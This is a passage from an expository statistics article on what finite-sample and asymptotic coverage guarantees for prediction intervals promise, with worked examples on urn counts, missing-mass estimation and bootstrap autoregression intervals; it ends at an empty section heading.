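# Finite-sample and asymptotic validity of prediction regions in forecasting

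## What a coverage guarantee for a forecast says

A prediction region is a set of values that a forecaster computes from past data and expects to contain a future observation with a stated probability. When the set is an interval, statisticians call it a prediction interval. Manufacturers, for example, need a prediction interval for the number of warranty claims so that they hold enough cash and spare parts, as *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* (2021) notes. The region's coverage is the probability that it contains the future observation. The nominal level, written 1 − α, is the coverage that the forecaster claims for the method, so a 90% interval has α = 0.1.

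A prediction region's coverage can differ from its nominal level. Statisticians call a method "valid" if its coverage reaches the nominal level at every sample size and for every distribution in a broad class, but they also use the word for methods that reach that level only as the amount of past data grows without bound. A forecaster with thirty past cases has good reason to ask which meaning applies, because the second does not guarantee the nominal level at that sample size.

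### One small forecast

R. A. Fisher published a formula for a prediction interval for normally distributed data in 1935. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, trace the term "prediction interval" to a 1953 paper by Proschan, who derived Fisher's interval again and remarked that "confidence interval" generally refers to population parameters. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, makes the same distinction in forecasting. A parameter is fixed but unknown, whereas a future value is still random when the forecaster makes the forecast, so the two intervals involve different kinds of probability statement.

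An example from Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, makes the difference concrete. In 1900 the students of Emanuel Czuber drew balls from an urn that held six, numbered 1 to 6, putting each ball back after the draw. After every 100 draws they wrote down how often ball 1 had come up. Their first nineteen counts, sorted from smallest to largest, were

10, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15, 15, 17, 17, 17, 17, 17, 18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 22, 22.

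The average is 16.526 and the standard deviation 3.306. Fisher's 95% prediction interval for the twentieth count is

16.526 ± 2.101 × 3.306 × √(1 + 1/19), or about 9.40 to 23.65.

The multiplier 2.101 is the value that Student's t distribution with 18 degrees of freedom exceeds 2.5% of the time. Shafer and Vovk print the interval as 9.55 to 23.51, which omits the square root, but both intervals contain the whole numbers 10 to 23. The twentieth count was 16, so the forecast was right.

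The same nineteen counts also give a 95% confidence interval for the mean, with √(1/19) in place of √(1 + 1/19), of about 14.93 to 18.12. This interval is meant to contain the long-run average of the counts, which for this urn is 100/6, or about 16.67, and it does. It would be a poor forecast of the next count, since ten of the nineteen observed counts lie outside it. As the number of counts grows, the confidence interval shrinks to a point, while the prediction interval settles near 9.4 to 24.0, because the next hundred draws are random no matter how well the urn is known.

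### What the 95% is a probability of

Before the students draw anything, three quantities in Fisher's formula are uncertain: the average of the first nineteen counts, their standard deviation, and the twentieth count. The 95% coverage is the probability, over the past sample and the future outcome together, that the interval will contain the twentieth count. If the whole exercise were repeated many times, each time with nineteen new counts, a new interval and a new twentieth count, the coverage would be the long-run share of repetitions in which the interval contained the twentieth count.

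So the 95% is a property of the procedure, as Shafer and Vovk stress, not of the range from 9.40 to 23.65. Here we know the composition of the urn, so we can calculate that the next count falls between 10 and 23 with probability 94.1%. A forecaster who has only the nineteen counts cannot do that calculation.

Writers call a stated level "nominal" to warn that a method may miss it. Tian and colleagues call a method exact if its coverage equals 1 − α, conservative if its coverage is at least 1 − α, and asymptotically correct if its coverage tends to 1 − α as the sample grows. They add that writers on nonparametric statistics often use "exact" for coverage of at least 1 − α. A reader therefore has to check whether a guarantee called "exact" is an equality or an inequality.

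### Exchangeable observations

Past data can support a probability about the future only under an assumption that links the two. Most guarantees in this field assume exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the past and future observations stays the same under any reordering. Shafer and Vovk illustrate this with a bag of tiles. Joe writes each observed value on a tile, shakes the tiles in a bag and gives the bag to Bill, who knows the joint distribution but not the original order. The observations are exchangeable if, given what Bill knows, every order of drawing the tiles is equally likely to be the original one.

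Independent draws from one distribution, such as Czuber's counts, are exchangeable. Draws can also be exchangeable without being independent. An example is two tosses of a coin picked at random from a pair, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other tails 90% of the time. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads each have probability 0.09, so the tosses are exchangeable. They are not independent, because a first head makes it more likely that the coin is the one that usually lands heads, which raises the chance of a second head from 50% to 82%. Draws without replacement from a finite set are also exchangeable but not independent, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) lists them alongside independent draws.

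Daily weather is not exchangeable, because the probability of a sequence depends on the order of its days. Suppose the first day is wet or dry with equal chance, and every later day repeats the day before with probability 0.9. The sequence wet, wet, dry has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045. Swapping the last two days gives wet, dry, wet, which has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. Both sequences have two wet days and one dry day, but the first is nine times as likely, even though each day has the same 50% chance of rain.

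*Predictive inference for time series* (2025) uses the same operation to make the general point that exchanging the last observation of a series with an earlier one can change the joint distribution substantially when nearby observations are strongly dependent. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) notes that a series can fail to be exchangeable through dependence over time or through a shift in its distribution, as when sales grow each year. The example of the two coins shows that dependence alone does not make a series non-exchangeable. Any two tosses there are related in the same way, whereas tomorrow's weather resembles today's more than last month's.

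### The two guarantees as formulas

Hong (2026), in *A new strategy for finite-sample valid prediction of future insurance claims*, sets the two kinds of validity side by side. Write Yₙ₊₁ for the next outcome and Cₙ for the region that a method computes from n past cases, together with the features of the new case if there are any. Write P for the distribution of a single case, with the probability taken over all n + 1 cases jointly. In slightly simplified notation, a method is asymptotically valid if

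lim (n → ∞) Pr(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ Cₙ) ≥ 1 − α, for every P,

and finite-sample valid if

Pr(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ Cₙ) ≥ 1 − α, for every n and every P.

Under the first guarantee, for any fixed distribution, the coverage approaches a limit of at least 1 − α as the sample grows. This does not bound the coverage at n = 30, or at any other particular sample size. Under the second, the coverage is at least 1 − α for every sample size and every distribution.

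The second guarantee implies the first, because coverage that is at least 90% at every n cannot approach a number below 90%. However, coverage might not have a limit, as with a method that has 91% coverage at even n and 95% at odd n, even though this method satisfies the second guarantee. *Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (2026) avoids this problem by stating its asymptotic result with a limit inferior, which is roughly the lowest level to which the coverage keeps returning as n grows. That level is 91% for the alternating method, and under this definition the second guarantee always implies the first.

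That paper also shows why readers need to check a theorem's formula as well as its heading. Its theorem on "finite-sample coverage" holds at a given sample size but includes error terms, and the asymptotic result follows when those terms vanish. The theorem is informative about finite samples, but it is weaker than finite-sample validity in Hong's sense, which allows no shortfall in coverage.

Asymptotic validity does not imply finite-sample validity. For example, a natural method uses the 90th percentile of the past values as a 90% upper limit for the next one. With ten past values, this is the ninth smallest. If the values are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the next value is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the combined order, so it falls below the upper limit with probability 9/11, or 81.8%. With 100 past values the probability is 90/101, or 89.1%,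 and with 1,000 it is 900/1001, or 89.9%. The method is asymptotically valid because this probability approaches 90% as the number of past values grows, but its coverage is below 90% at every sample size divisible by ten.

### "Every n" and "every distribution" are separate promises

Hong's second formula contains two promises, and a method can keep either one without the other. Fisher's interval for the urn counts, usually called the Student t prediction interval, keeps the promise about n. The reason lies in the ratio on which Fisher built it,

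(average of the past values − next value) / (S × √(1 + 1/n)),

where S is the sample standard deviation. The subtraction cancels the unknown mean and the division cancels the unknown scale. For normal data the ratio has a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, as *Tolerance and Prediction Intervals for Non-normal Models* (2020) sets out, whatever the mean and variance. The coverage is then exactly 95% even at n = 2. The price at that size is a multiplier of 12.7, against 1.96 for a very large sample, and so an interval that is usually too wide to use.

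All of this holds only for normally distributed data. *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2017) notes that the interval depends on normality "regardless of sample size". The forecast is for a single new value, whose distribution does not change as the sample grows, even though the distribution of the sample average approaches normal.

Exponentially distributed waiting times, which have a long right tail, show how far the t interval's coverage can be from its nominal level. Suppose their mean and standard deviation are both 1. Even with unlimited data, the 99% interval settles at 1 ± 2.576, and the next waiting time exceeds the upper end, 3.576, with probability 2.8%. The interval therefore misses almost three times as often as it should. At the 95% level, the errors in the two tails happen to nearly cancel and the coverage is 94.8%, so checking only that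 level would miss the problem. Czuber's counts are binomial, which is close enough to normal for the 95% to be about right.

For a 90% nominal level, the two promises give four combinations:

| | For normal data | For every distribution, with independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| **At every n** | Student t interval | Limits at suitably chosen ranks of the past values |
| **Only in the limit** | Average ± 1.645 standard deviations | 90th percentile of the past values as an upper limit |

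This distinction also explains how two seemingly conflicting claims about parametric methods can both be correct. These methods assume a family of distributions with finitely many unknown numbers. Hong requires coverage for all distributions and states that no parametric method can produce a finite-sample valid interval. Tian and colleagues require coverage for all members of the assumed family and describe parametric methods with exact coverage at any sample size.

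Even Hong's statement needs a narrow reading. Deriving the probability from a model rules out the stronger guarantee, but using a model to shape the region does not. Eck and Crawford (2019), in *Efficient and minimal length parametric conformal prediction regions*, use a parametric model to shape their regions but get the coverage from conformal prediction, which compares a candidate value with the past data by rank. Their coverage guarantee therefore holds even when the model is wrong.

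### Every distribution in which class?

The phrase "every distribution" always carries a restriction, which authors do not always state next to the formula. Hong's two definitions assume independent cases from one distribution. The theorem in Hong's *Conformal prediction of future insurance claims in the regression problem* (2025) covers the larger class of exchangeable sequences. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) defines its "distribution-free" guarantee for past and new cases drawn independently from the same distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same term to mean that the result needs no smoothness condition and no parametric model. In each case, the guarantee allows any shape of distribution but still requires an assumption about how the observations relate to one another.

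Some such assumption is unavoidable. If the class contained every joint distribution of past and future, then for each value y it would include a case in which the next outcome is y regardless of the past. To have 90% coverage in all of these cases, a region would have to contain each possible value with probability at least 90%, and a forecaster could learn nothing from it.

To rely on either guarantee, the forecaster must assume that the data come from the stated class. Cella and Martin (2020), in *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction*, observe that the usefulness of the asymptotic guarantee also depends on whether the forecaster will assume that n has passed an unknown threshold.

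## Why a guarantee in the limit names no sample size

The unknown threshold that Cella and Martin mention comes from the definition of a limit. Suppose a method's coverage tends to 90% for every distribution P in some class. Then for each P and each tolerance ε > 0 there is a sample size N(P, ε) such that

|Pr(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ Cₙ) − 0.90| ≤ ε for every n ≥ N(P, ε).

With ε = 0.01, the coverage lies between 89% and 91% once there are at least N(P, 0.01) observations. But the forecaster does not know P, so does not know N(P, 0.01). The definition also sets no upper bound on N as P varies over the class.

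Sometimes N is the same for every P. If the upper limit for the next value is again the 90th percentile of the past values, its coverage falls short of 90% by exactly 0.9/(n + 1) for every continuous distribution and every n divisible by ten. This shortfall is less than one percentage point from n = 90 onward. A forecaster can use that number, but it comes from a formula for the coverage at each n and can't be derived from the fact that the coverage tends to 90%.

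Asymptotic validity alone guarantees no coverage at any particular n. A rule that returns the empty set until n reaches a million, and a region with 90% coverage from then on, is asymptotically valid even though its coverage at n = 999,999 is zero. It would still be asymptotically valid with any other number in place of the million. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, gives the same kind of example for estimation. An estimator that equals 42 for every n below 10¹⁰, and the standard maximum likelihood estimate thereafter, has the same asymptotic properties as maximum likelihood. Geyer uses it to explain Lucien Le Cam's 1986 remark that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n".

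Nobody would use either rule, of course. If every sensible method approached its limit quickly, the point would be a logician's quibble.

### Predicting a value already seen

Here is a sensible method that can approach its limit very slowly. A retailer wants a set of products that will contain the next customer's order, and uses the set of all products that customers have ordered so far. The region misses exactly when the next order is for a new product. If the orders are independent draws, and p(x) is the probability of product x, then

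coverage at n = 1 − Σₓ p(x)(1 − p(x))ⁿ,

because product x comes next with probability p(x) and is absent from the n past orders with probability (1 − p(x))ⁿ. The sum shrinks to zero as n grows, so the coverage tends to 1 for every discrete distribution. The rule is therefore asymptotically valid at the 90% level, and at every other level too.

With K equally likely products the formula becomes 1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. After 1,000 orders the coverage is about 63% if K is 1,000 and 9.5% if K is 10,000. Reaching 90% takes about 2.3K orders, since 2.3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 10. Other distributions behave quite differently:

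| Distribution of the values | Coverage at n = 1,000 | n needed for 90% | n needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 99.9% | 14 | 144 |
| Probabilities proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 97.8% | about 50 | about 4,800 |
| 1,000 equally likely values | 63.2% | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 10,000 equally likely values | 9.5% | 23,025 | 46,050 |

Since the limit here is 1, the last two columns are N(P, 0.1) and N(P, 0.01). Which distribution needs more observations depends on the target. The distribution whose probabilities fall off as 1/x² needs about a fiftieth as many observations as the uniform distribution on 1,000 values to reach 90%, but slightly more than the uniform distribution to reach 99%.

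The same problem arises in classification, for instance when software must identify people in photographs and some of them are people it has never seen. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines conformal methods, which calibrate by ranks and reach their nominal level at every sample size when the full list of labels is known. If the list is unknown and the user substitutes the labels seen so far, coverage cannot exceed one minus the probability of a new label. In one standard model that probability is θ/(θ + n), where θ > 0 governs how often new labels appear. With θ = n = 100, a nominal 90% region has coverage of at most 50%. The ceiling reaches 90% only when n = 9θ, so a user who does not know θ cannot tell how large a sample that requires.

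### Pointwise and uniform limits

For any sample size n, the retailer's rule has coverage of about 9.5% if there are 10n equally likely products, and about 0.1% if there are 1,000n. So at every sample size, coverage can be arbitrarily close to zero for some discrete distributions, even though it tends to 1 for each distribution as n grows.

Statisticians describe this by distinguishing two kinds of limit. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2025), in *Can we have it all?*, define both for confidence sets, and the definitions carry over to prediction regions. The asymptotic validity of the previous section is the pointwise kind. A method is asymptotically valid uniformly if

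lim inf (n → ∞) [ inf over P of Pr(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ Cₙ) ] ≥ 1 − α.

The pointwise definition fixes P and lets n grow, while the uniform definition uses the worst P at each n and then takes the limit. *Distribution-uniform anytime-valid sequential inference and the Robbins-Siegmund distributions* (2023) draws the same contrast for the central limit theorem, whose usual statement is pointwise.

*Testing Sign Agreement* (2026) describes the difference between pointwise and uniform validity as largely technical in many econometric applications, where reasonable assumptions turn a pointwise result into a uniform one. The exceptions are problems in which the limiting distribution jumps as a parameter changes. In these problems, a test can be valid pointwise and still have an error rate above α at every sample size along some sequence of distributions, one for each n. The retailer's rule fails in this way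 along the sequence with K = 10n.

### Which guarantees yield a sample size

A uniform limit is stronger than a pointwise one because a single N(ε) works for every P in the class, but it still doesn't give the value of N(ε). For example, the rule that returns the empty set until n reaches a million has a uniform limit.

Derumigny and colleagues prove that, given a uniformly valid confidence set at level 1 − α and any slightly lower level, there is another confidence set that attains the lower level at every n. This set is the whole range of possible values until n reaches some n\*, and the original set afterwards. The uniform limit implies that a suitable n\* exists but does not give its value, which a forecaster would need to carry out the construction.

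Theorems about convergence rates add some information. Suppose the shortfall in coverage is at most C/√n for every P in the class, for some constant C that the theorem leaves unspecified. The bound then halves whenever the sample quadruples, which is useful for planning. But guaranteeing a shortfall of at most one percentage point with this bound takes 10,000 observations if C = 1 and a million if C = 10, so the theorem doesn't give the required sample size.

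A usable sample size requires a bound with every constant filled in, and that usually requires a number from outside the data. Suppose the retailer knows that the catalogue holds at most K products. The quantity p(1 − p)ⁿ is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), where it is below 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718. The K terms therefore add up to less than K/(en), and the coverage is above

1 − K/(en)

for every distribution on K values and every n. With K = 1,000, coverage of 90% is certain from 3,679 orders. This is more than the 2,302 in the table because equal probabilities are not the worst case. At n = 3,000 the coverage is 95% for 1,000 equally likely products, but only 87.8% if 999 products have probability 1/3,001 each and one bestseller takes the rest.

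| Guarantee | What it asserts | Sample size for a shortfall of at most ε |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise limit | For each P, coverage tends to at least 1 − α | N(P, ε), which depends on the unknown P |
| Uniform limit | The lowest coverage over the class tends to at least 1 − α | One N(ε) for the whole class, of unknown size |
| Uniform rate, unknown constant | Shortfall at most C/√n for every P, for some C | (C/ε)², with C unknown |
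| Explicit bound at each n | Shortfall at most b(n) for every P, with b(n) known | The n from which b(n) stays at or below ε |

Finite-sample validity is the case of the explicit bound where b(n) = 0, so the guarantee holds at every sample size. In other cases, the outside number may limit how heavy a distribution's tails are. Derumigny and colleagues, for example, assume a bound on the kurtosis, which measures tail weight. They widen the usual confidence interval for a mean by an amount that vanishes as n grows, and the wider interval keeps its confidence level at every n.

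### The case against the worst case

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that the uniform standard is too strict for a classifier's error rate in machine learning. A uniform bound lets the worst distribution change with the sample size, they argue, whereas in practice the source of the data stays fixed as the learner collects more. They find problems in which the error falls exponentially for every distribution, though no uniform guarantee is possible. The retailer's rule has the same pattern. With K equally likely products, the shortfall from 1 is at most e^(−n/K), which falls exponentially in n for each K, but no single rate covers all K.

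This seems partly right, since a shop with fifty products has no reason to worry about catalogues of a million. But the shop cannot learn from a pointwise theorem which case it is in. Bousquet and colleagues also show that some learning problems require arbitrarily slow rates. In these problems, for any algorithm and any sequence that falls to zero, however slowly, some distribution keeps the error above a fixed fraction of a slowed-down version of that sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. They accept that the learner then cannot predict how fast the error will fall.

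Their argument also assumes a learner who can gather more data and watch the error fall. This holds for many machine learning projects, but not for a manufacturer that has thirty past warranty periods and must set aside cash this year.

### What the data can reveal

A forecaster might reply that N need not come from a theorem, because forecasters can tell from the data whether the coverage is adequate. Geyer takes roughly this view. He calls asymptotics "only a heuristic" and recommends checking it by simulation at the actual sample size. In a genetics example, his simulations showed a bias that needed correcting with 500 related individuals, but the problem went away with 2,000.

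A simulation needs a distribution to draw from, though, and the choice of distribution can hide the shortfall in coverage. Suppose the retailer has 1,000 orders from 10,000 equally likely products, and tests the rule by drawing artificial orders from the 1,000 real ones. The artificial orders can include only the 950 or so products that have already sold, so the simulated coverage is about 65%, while the true coverage is 9.5%. Geyer warns that resampling the data works only when they already resemble the true distribution, which takes a large sample. His own checks simulate from a parametric model instead.

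Holding data back works much better here. Set one order aside and ask whether its product appears among the other n − 1. If it does not, the rule would have missed it. Doing this for each order in turn gives a fraction of misses equal to

(number of products ordered exactly once) / n,

because a product disappears from the remaining orders only if it occurred once. This is the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen probability, meaning the total probability of all values absent from the sample. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and it bears his name and Alan Turing's. Its average over samples equals the average unseen probability after n − 1 observations, as Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, point out. With 1,000 orders from 10,000 equally likely products, about 905 products will appear exactly once. The estimate is then 90.5% unseen, and the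 retailer learns that the rule's coverage is about 9.5% without knowing K.

The estimate is also fairly accurate. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that its worst mean squared error over all distributions lies between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, apart from a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/n. Without the remainder, the typical error is at most about 2.5 percentage points at n = 1,000 and 14 points at n = 30. These figures are not guaranteed at either sample size, because the remainder has no stated size. Rajaraman and colleagues also quote an early bound by McAllester and Schapire with explicit constants. At n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, it limits the error to about 2.1, which is uninformative because the quantity being estimated lies between 0 and 1. The bound drops below ten percentage points only after more than a million observations.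 Explicit bounds yield a sample size, but it may be far larger than the forecaster needs.

*Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) extends the leave-one-out idea to the probability that a new observation falls near a value seen exactly k times, for k of at least 1 and any fixed notion of "near". For k up to n/2, and however much the neighbourhoods overlap, the worst-case mean squared error of the leave-one-out estimate is of order √k/n, with explicit constants.

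Xie and colleagues derive a finite-sample guarantee from the Good–Turing count M₁, the number of labels seen exactly once. Under exchangeability, for any n and any u between 0 and 1, the probability that the next label is new and that (M₁ + 1)/(n + 1) is at most u is at most u. This holds because, if the next label is new, M₁ + 1 of the n + 1 labels occur exactly once, and the last position is no more likely than any other to hold one of them. So the retailer can return the products seen so far and add a "joker", a symbol that stands for every unseen product, whenever (M₁ + 1)/(n + 1) exceeds 10%. The region then misses only if the next product is new and the ratio is at most 10%, which happens with probability at most 10%. The amended rule is therefore finite-sample valid for every exchangeable sequence, but a region containing the joker excludes nothing. With 1,000 orders from 1,000 equally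 likely products, the ratio is about 37%, so the rule adds the joker.

A forecaster can check any prediction region by holding back some past cases, building the region from the others and counting how many of the held-back outcomes it contains. If the held-back cases are exchangeable with the rest, this tests the coverage at the reduced sample size, subject to the usual sampling error. For example, if a forecaster with thirty cases holds back ten, a region with a true coverage of 74% would still contain all ten outcomes one time in twenty. The check is evidence about only one method, one source of data and one sample size. When it succeeds, it justifies relying on the region at that sample size, and the limit theorem adds nothing to that justification.

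Even this approach fails when events are very rare. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator can learn the unseen probability to within an arbitrarily small percentage of its value for every distribution, even if the required sample size may depend on the distribution. Their proof constructs pairs of distributions that, with some fixed positive probability, produce identical samples but have unseen probabilities in the ratio 7 to 5. The error they establish is only one part in ten thousand, and they did not try to enlarge it, so the theorem rules out convergence but does not show that estimates must be bad.

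An error of two or three percentage points is tolerable for a 90% region but not for a 99.9% region. At n = 1,000, an unseen probability of 0.1% corresponds to about one value seen exactly once, and chance could easily make that count zero or two. Mossel and Ohannessian prove a parallel result for continuous data, about the probability that the next observation exceeds the largest so far, such as a flood passing the highest on record. Assumptions about the tail can make it possible to estimate such probabilities with small relative error. For example, the ratio of the Good–Turing estimate to the true unseen probability converges to 1 for power-law distributions, but not for geometric ones such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ....

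## Plug-in, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals in small samples

Several standard prediction intervals cover less often than their nominal level even on normal data, whereas the retailer's rule did badly only with an awkward distribution. For the simplest of these intervals, the shortfall has an exact formula.

### Treating estimates as the truth

If a forecaster knew the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution, the interval μ ± 1.96σ would contain the next value 95% of the time. The plug-in interval puts the sample average and the sample standard deviation S in their place, as if these estimates were the true values. It contains the next value when the distance between that value and the average is at most 1.96 S. Dividing this distance by S√(1 + 1/n) gives Fisher's ratio, so

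coverage = P(|t with n − 1 degrees of freedom| ≤ 1.96/√(1 + 1/n)).

| n | Coverage of average ± 1.96 S | Half-width needed for 95% (t interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.4% | 15.56 S |
| 5 | 85.2% | 3.04 S |
| 10 | 90.6% | 2.37 S |
| 30 | 93.6% | 2.08 S |
| 100 | 94.6% | 1.99 S |

These figures hold for every mean and standard deviation. Except at very small n, the shortfall is close to 0.39/n and drops below one percentage point at about 40 observations. For Czuber's nineteen counts, the plug-in interval runs from 10.05 to 23.01, so it excludes 10, which the t interval includes. For the urn he used, excluding 10 lowers the probability that the interval contains the next count from 94.1% to 92.0%.

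The t interval corrects the plug-in interval in two ways. At n = 10, the factor √(1 + 1/n) allows for the error in the average and raises the coverage from 90.6% to 91.8%. Replacing 1.96 with 2.262 allows for the error in S and raises the coverage to 95%.

Neither correction helps when the data are not normal, as the exponential waiting times showed. Both intervals converge to μ ± 1.96σ as n grows. That range covers 100% of a uniform distribution, but its coverage can be far lower for other distributions. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 74% for distributions with a finite variance, and some distributions on three values come arbitrarily close to that. One-sided limits can be less accurate than two-sided ones. The usual 95% upper limit for exponential waiting times converges to 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and 7.1% of waiting times exceed it.

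### Why errors in both directions do not cancel

Estimation error lowers average coverage, even though an estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low. Outcomes become rarer further into the tail, so raising an upper limit adds less coverage than lowering it by the same amount removes. For example, the true 90% upper limit for a standard normal value is 1.28. A limit that is 0.5 too high has 96.3% coverage and one that is 0.5 too low has 78.3%, for an average of 87.3%.

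Tian and colleagues show more generally that, under smoothness conditions, the coverage of a plug-in upper limit is 1 − α + c/n plus smaller terms. The constant c combines the bias of the estimates with their variance, weighted in proportion to the curvature in the example above. In most problems c depends on the unknown parameters and has no closed form.

Beran's calibration bootstrap of 1990 estimates the correction to the plug-in limit by simulation. The forecaster draws an artificial sample of size n from the fitted model and refits the model to it, then draws an artificial next value from the original fitted model and records the probability that the refitted model assigns to values below it. If the 95th percentile of the recorded probabilities over many repetitions is 0.97, the forecaster uses the 97th percentile of the original fitted model as the 95% upper limit. This reduces the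 error in coverage from order 1/n to order 1/n². If the sample is complete and comes from a normal distribution, or from any other family formed by shifting and stretching a known shape, coverage is exact at every n apart from simulation error.

A simpler bootstrap draws future values from the refitted models and uses their percentiles as the interval's limits. Tian and colleagues show that its error is still of order 1/n, and in their simulations with gamma-distributed data it did no better than the plug-in method. The normal case with maximum likelihood estimates suggests why. The refitted means have variance σ̂²/n around the original estimate, which widens the distribution of simulated values, but the refitted variances average only (1 − 1/n)σ̂². The simulated values therefore have total variance σ̂², the same variance that the plug-in interval uses.

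In some problems, the plug-in interval has the wrong coverage even in large samples. Suppose a manufacturer has seen the claims on n units and wants to predict the number of claims on the next n units, which have the same claim probability. The plug-in interval accounts only for the randomness of the future count, but the forecast error also includes the randomness of the past count, which is just as large. However large n is, a nominal 95% interval therefore has coverage of only about P(|Z| ≤ 1.96/√2), or 83.4%, where Z is standard normal. The plug-in method works here only if the future group is small relative to the past one. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) shows a similar failure for forecasts of how many more units will fail in a group already under observation.

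### Bootstrapping an autoregression

An autoregression predicts each value of a series from the values just before it. Politis and Wu (2023), in *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap*, study models such as

Xₜ = m(Xₜ₋₁) + εₜ,

where m is an unknown smooth function and the errors εₜ are independent draws from an unknown distribution. Their quantile interval takes four steps:

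1. Estimate m by local averaging, so that m̂(x) is a weighted average of the values that followed past values near x.
2. Compute the residuals Xₜ − m̂(Xₜ₋₁) and subtract their average.
3. Start from the last observed value X_T, add a randomly drawn residual to m̂(X_T), and feed the result back into m̂ for each further step ahead.
4. Repeat step 3 several hundred times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated values.

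The coverage of this interval tends to 95% as the series grows. It is still a plug-in interval, though, because every simulated future uses m̂ as if it were m. The actual one-step forecast error is

X_T₊₁ − m̂(X_T) = [m(X_T) − m̂(X_T)] + ε_T₊₁,

and the simulation reproduces only the last term.

A "pertinent" interval, a notion that Politis introduced in 2015, reproduces the estimation error in brackets as well:

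1. Use m̂ and resampled residuals to generate an artificial series as long as the real one.
2. Estimate m again from the artificial series, which gives m̂\*.
3. Reset the last artificial value to X_T, so that the forecast starts from the actual present.
4. Generate an artificial future with m̂, forecast it with m̂\*, and record the difference.
5. Repeat many times and add the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences to the real forecast.

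In step 4, m̂ stands in for the truth and m̂\* for the estimate, so m̂ − m̂\* imitates the unknown error m − m̂. Refitting the model to each artificial series is not enough by itself to imitate this error. *Robust bootstrap prediction intervals for univariate and multivariate autoregressive time series models* (Beyaztas and Shang, 2020) describes an established procedure for linear autoregressions that also refits the model, but then generates the future values from the refitted coefficients and takes their percentiles, as the simpler bootstrap above does.

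Fitted residuals tend to be smaller than the true errors because the forecaster fits m̂ to the same data. A predictive residual is the difference between Xₜ and its forecast from a model fitted without Xₜ. When the model is the average of n values, each predictive residual is n/(n − 1) times the fitted one, or 11% larger at n = 10.

Politis and Wu tested these choices on the model Xₜ = log(Xₜ₋₁² + 1) + εₜ with standard normal errors. They generated 5,000 series of each length T and built nominal 95% intervals. The table shows coverage, with average length in brackets. All four bootstrap intervals use an averaging window half the usual width, and the pertinent ones are centred on the estimated mean. The last row is for an interval that uses the true model.

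| Interval, residuals | 1 step, T = 50 | 1 step, T = 100 | 1 step, T = 200 | 5 steps, T = 50 | 5 steps, T = 100 | 5 steps, T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile, fitted | 88.4% (3.64) | 91.6% (3.74) | 93.6% (3.80) | 90.7% (4.62) | 92.7% (4.71) | 93.7% (4.77) |
| Quantile, predictive | 91.4% (4.03) | 93.7% (3.99) | 94.2% (3.95) | 93.4% (5.02) | 94.3% (4.97) | 94.9% (4.94) |
| Pertinent, fitted | 90.6% (3.99) | 93.1% (3.97) | 94.0% (3.94) | 91.9% (4.76) | 93.1% (4.80) | 93.9% (4.83) |
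| Pertinent, predictive | 93.6% (4.41) | 94.9% (4.22) | 94.7% (4.09) | 94.3% (5.16) | 94.7% (5.07) | 94.7% (5.00) |
| True model known | 94.7% (3.88) | 95.1% (3.89) | 95.1% (3.88) | 94.2% (4.84) | 94.4% (4.84) | 94.6% (4.84) |

With 50 observations, the one-step quantile interval with fitted residuals misses the future value more than twice as often as it should. Using both predictive residuals and pertinence recovers most of the lost coverage, but the interval is then 14% longer than one built from the true model. Predictive residuals add 3.0 percentage points of coverage at one step and 2.7 at five steps, while pertinence adds 2.2 and 1.2. With the usual averaging window, the five-step quantile interval at T = 50 has coverage of 88.7% instead of 90.7%.

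All four intervals have the same limit because the terms in which they differ vanish as the sample grows. The estimation error m − m̂ shrinks to zero, so an interval can omit it and still be asymptotically valid. Leaving out one observation also changes the fit less. At T = 50 neither effect is negligible, so a theorem about the limit cannot be used to rank the four methods. Politis and Wu recommend the pertinent interval with predictive residuals, partly because a forecaster may not know how long the series must be to use the quantile interval.

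Good coverage is harder to achieve in the second model, where the size of the errors depends on the previous value. At T = 50 and one step ahead, the quantile interval with fitted residuals has coverage of about 84%. The recommended interval has coverage of 93.4%, but its average length is 4.71, compared with 3.39 for the true model. At T = 200 its coverage is 93.2%, so four times as much data brought it no closer to 95%.

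Wu and Politis (2023), in *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models*, study the case where m has a known form but unknown parameters, and warn that even pertinent intervals may undercover in short series. Zhang and Politis (2021), in *Ridge Regression Revisited*, prefer the bootstrap to conformal prediction because it captures the variability of the estimates. This helps describe where the forecast error comes from, but it does not give a lower bound on coverage at any particular series length. The simulated coverage percentages are averages over thousands of series, so coverage for a particular series can be lower.

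### A Bayesian interval without a parametric family

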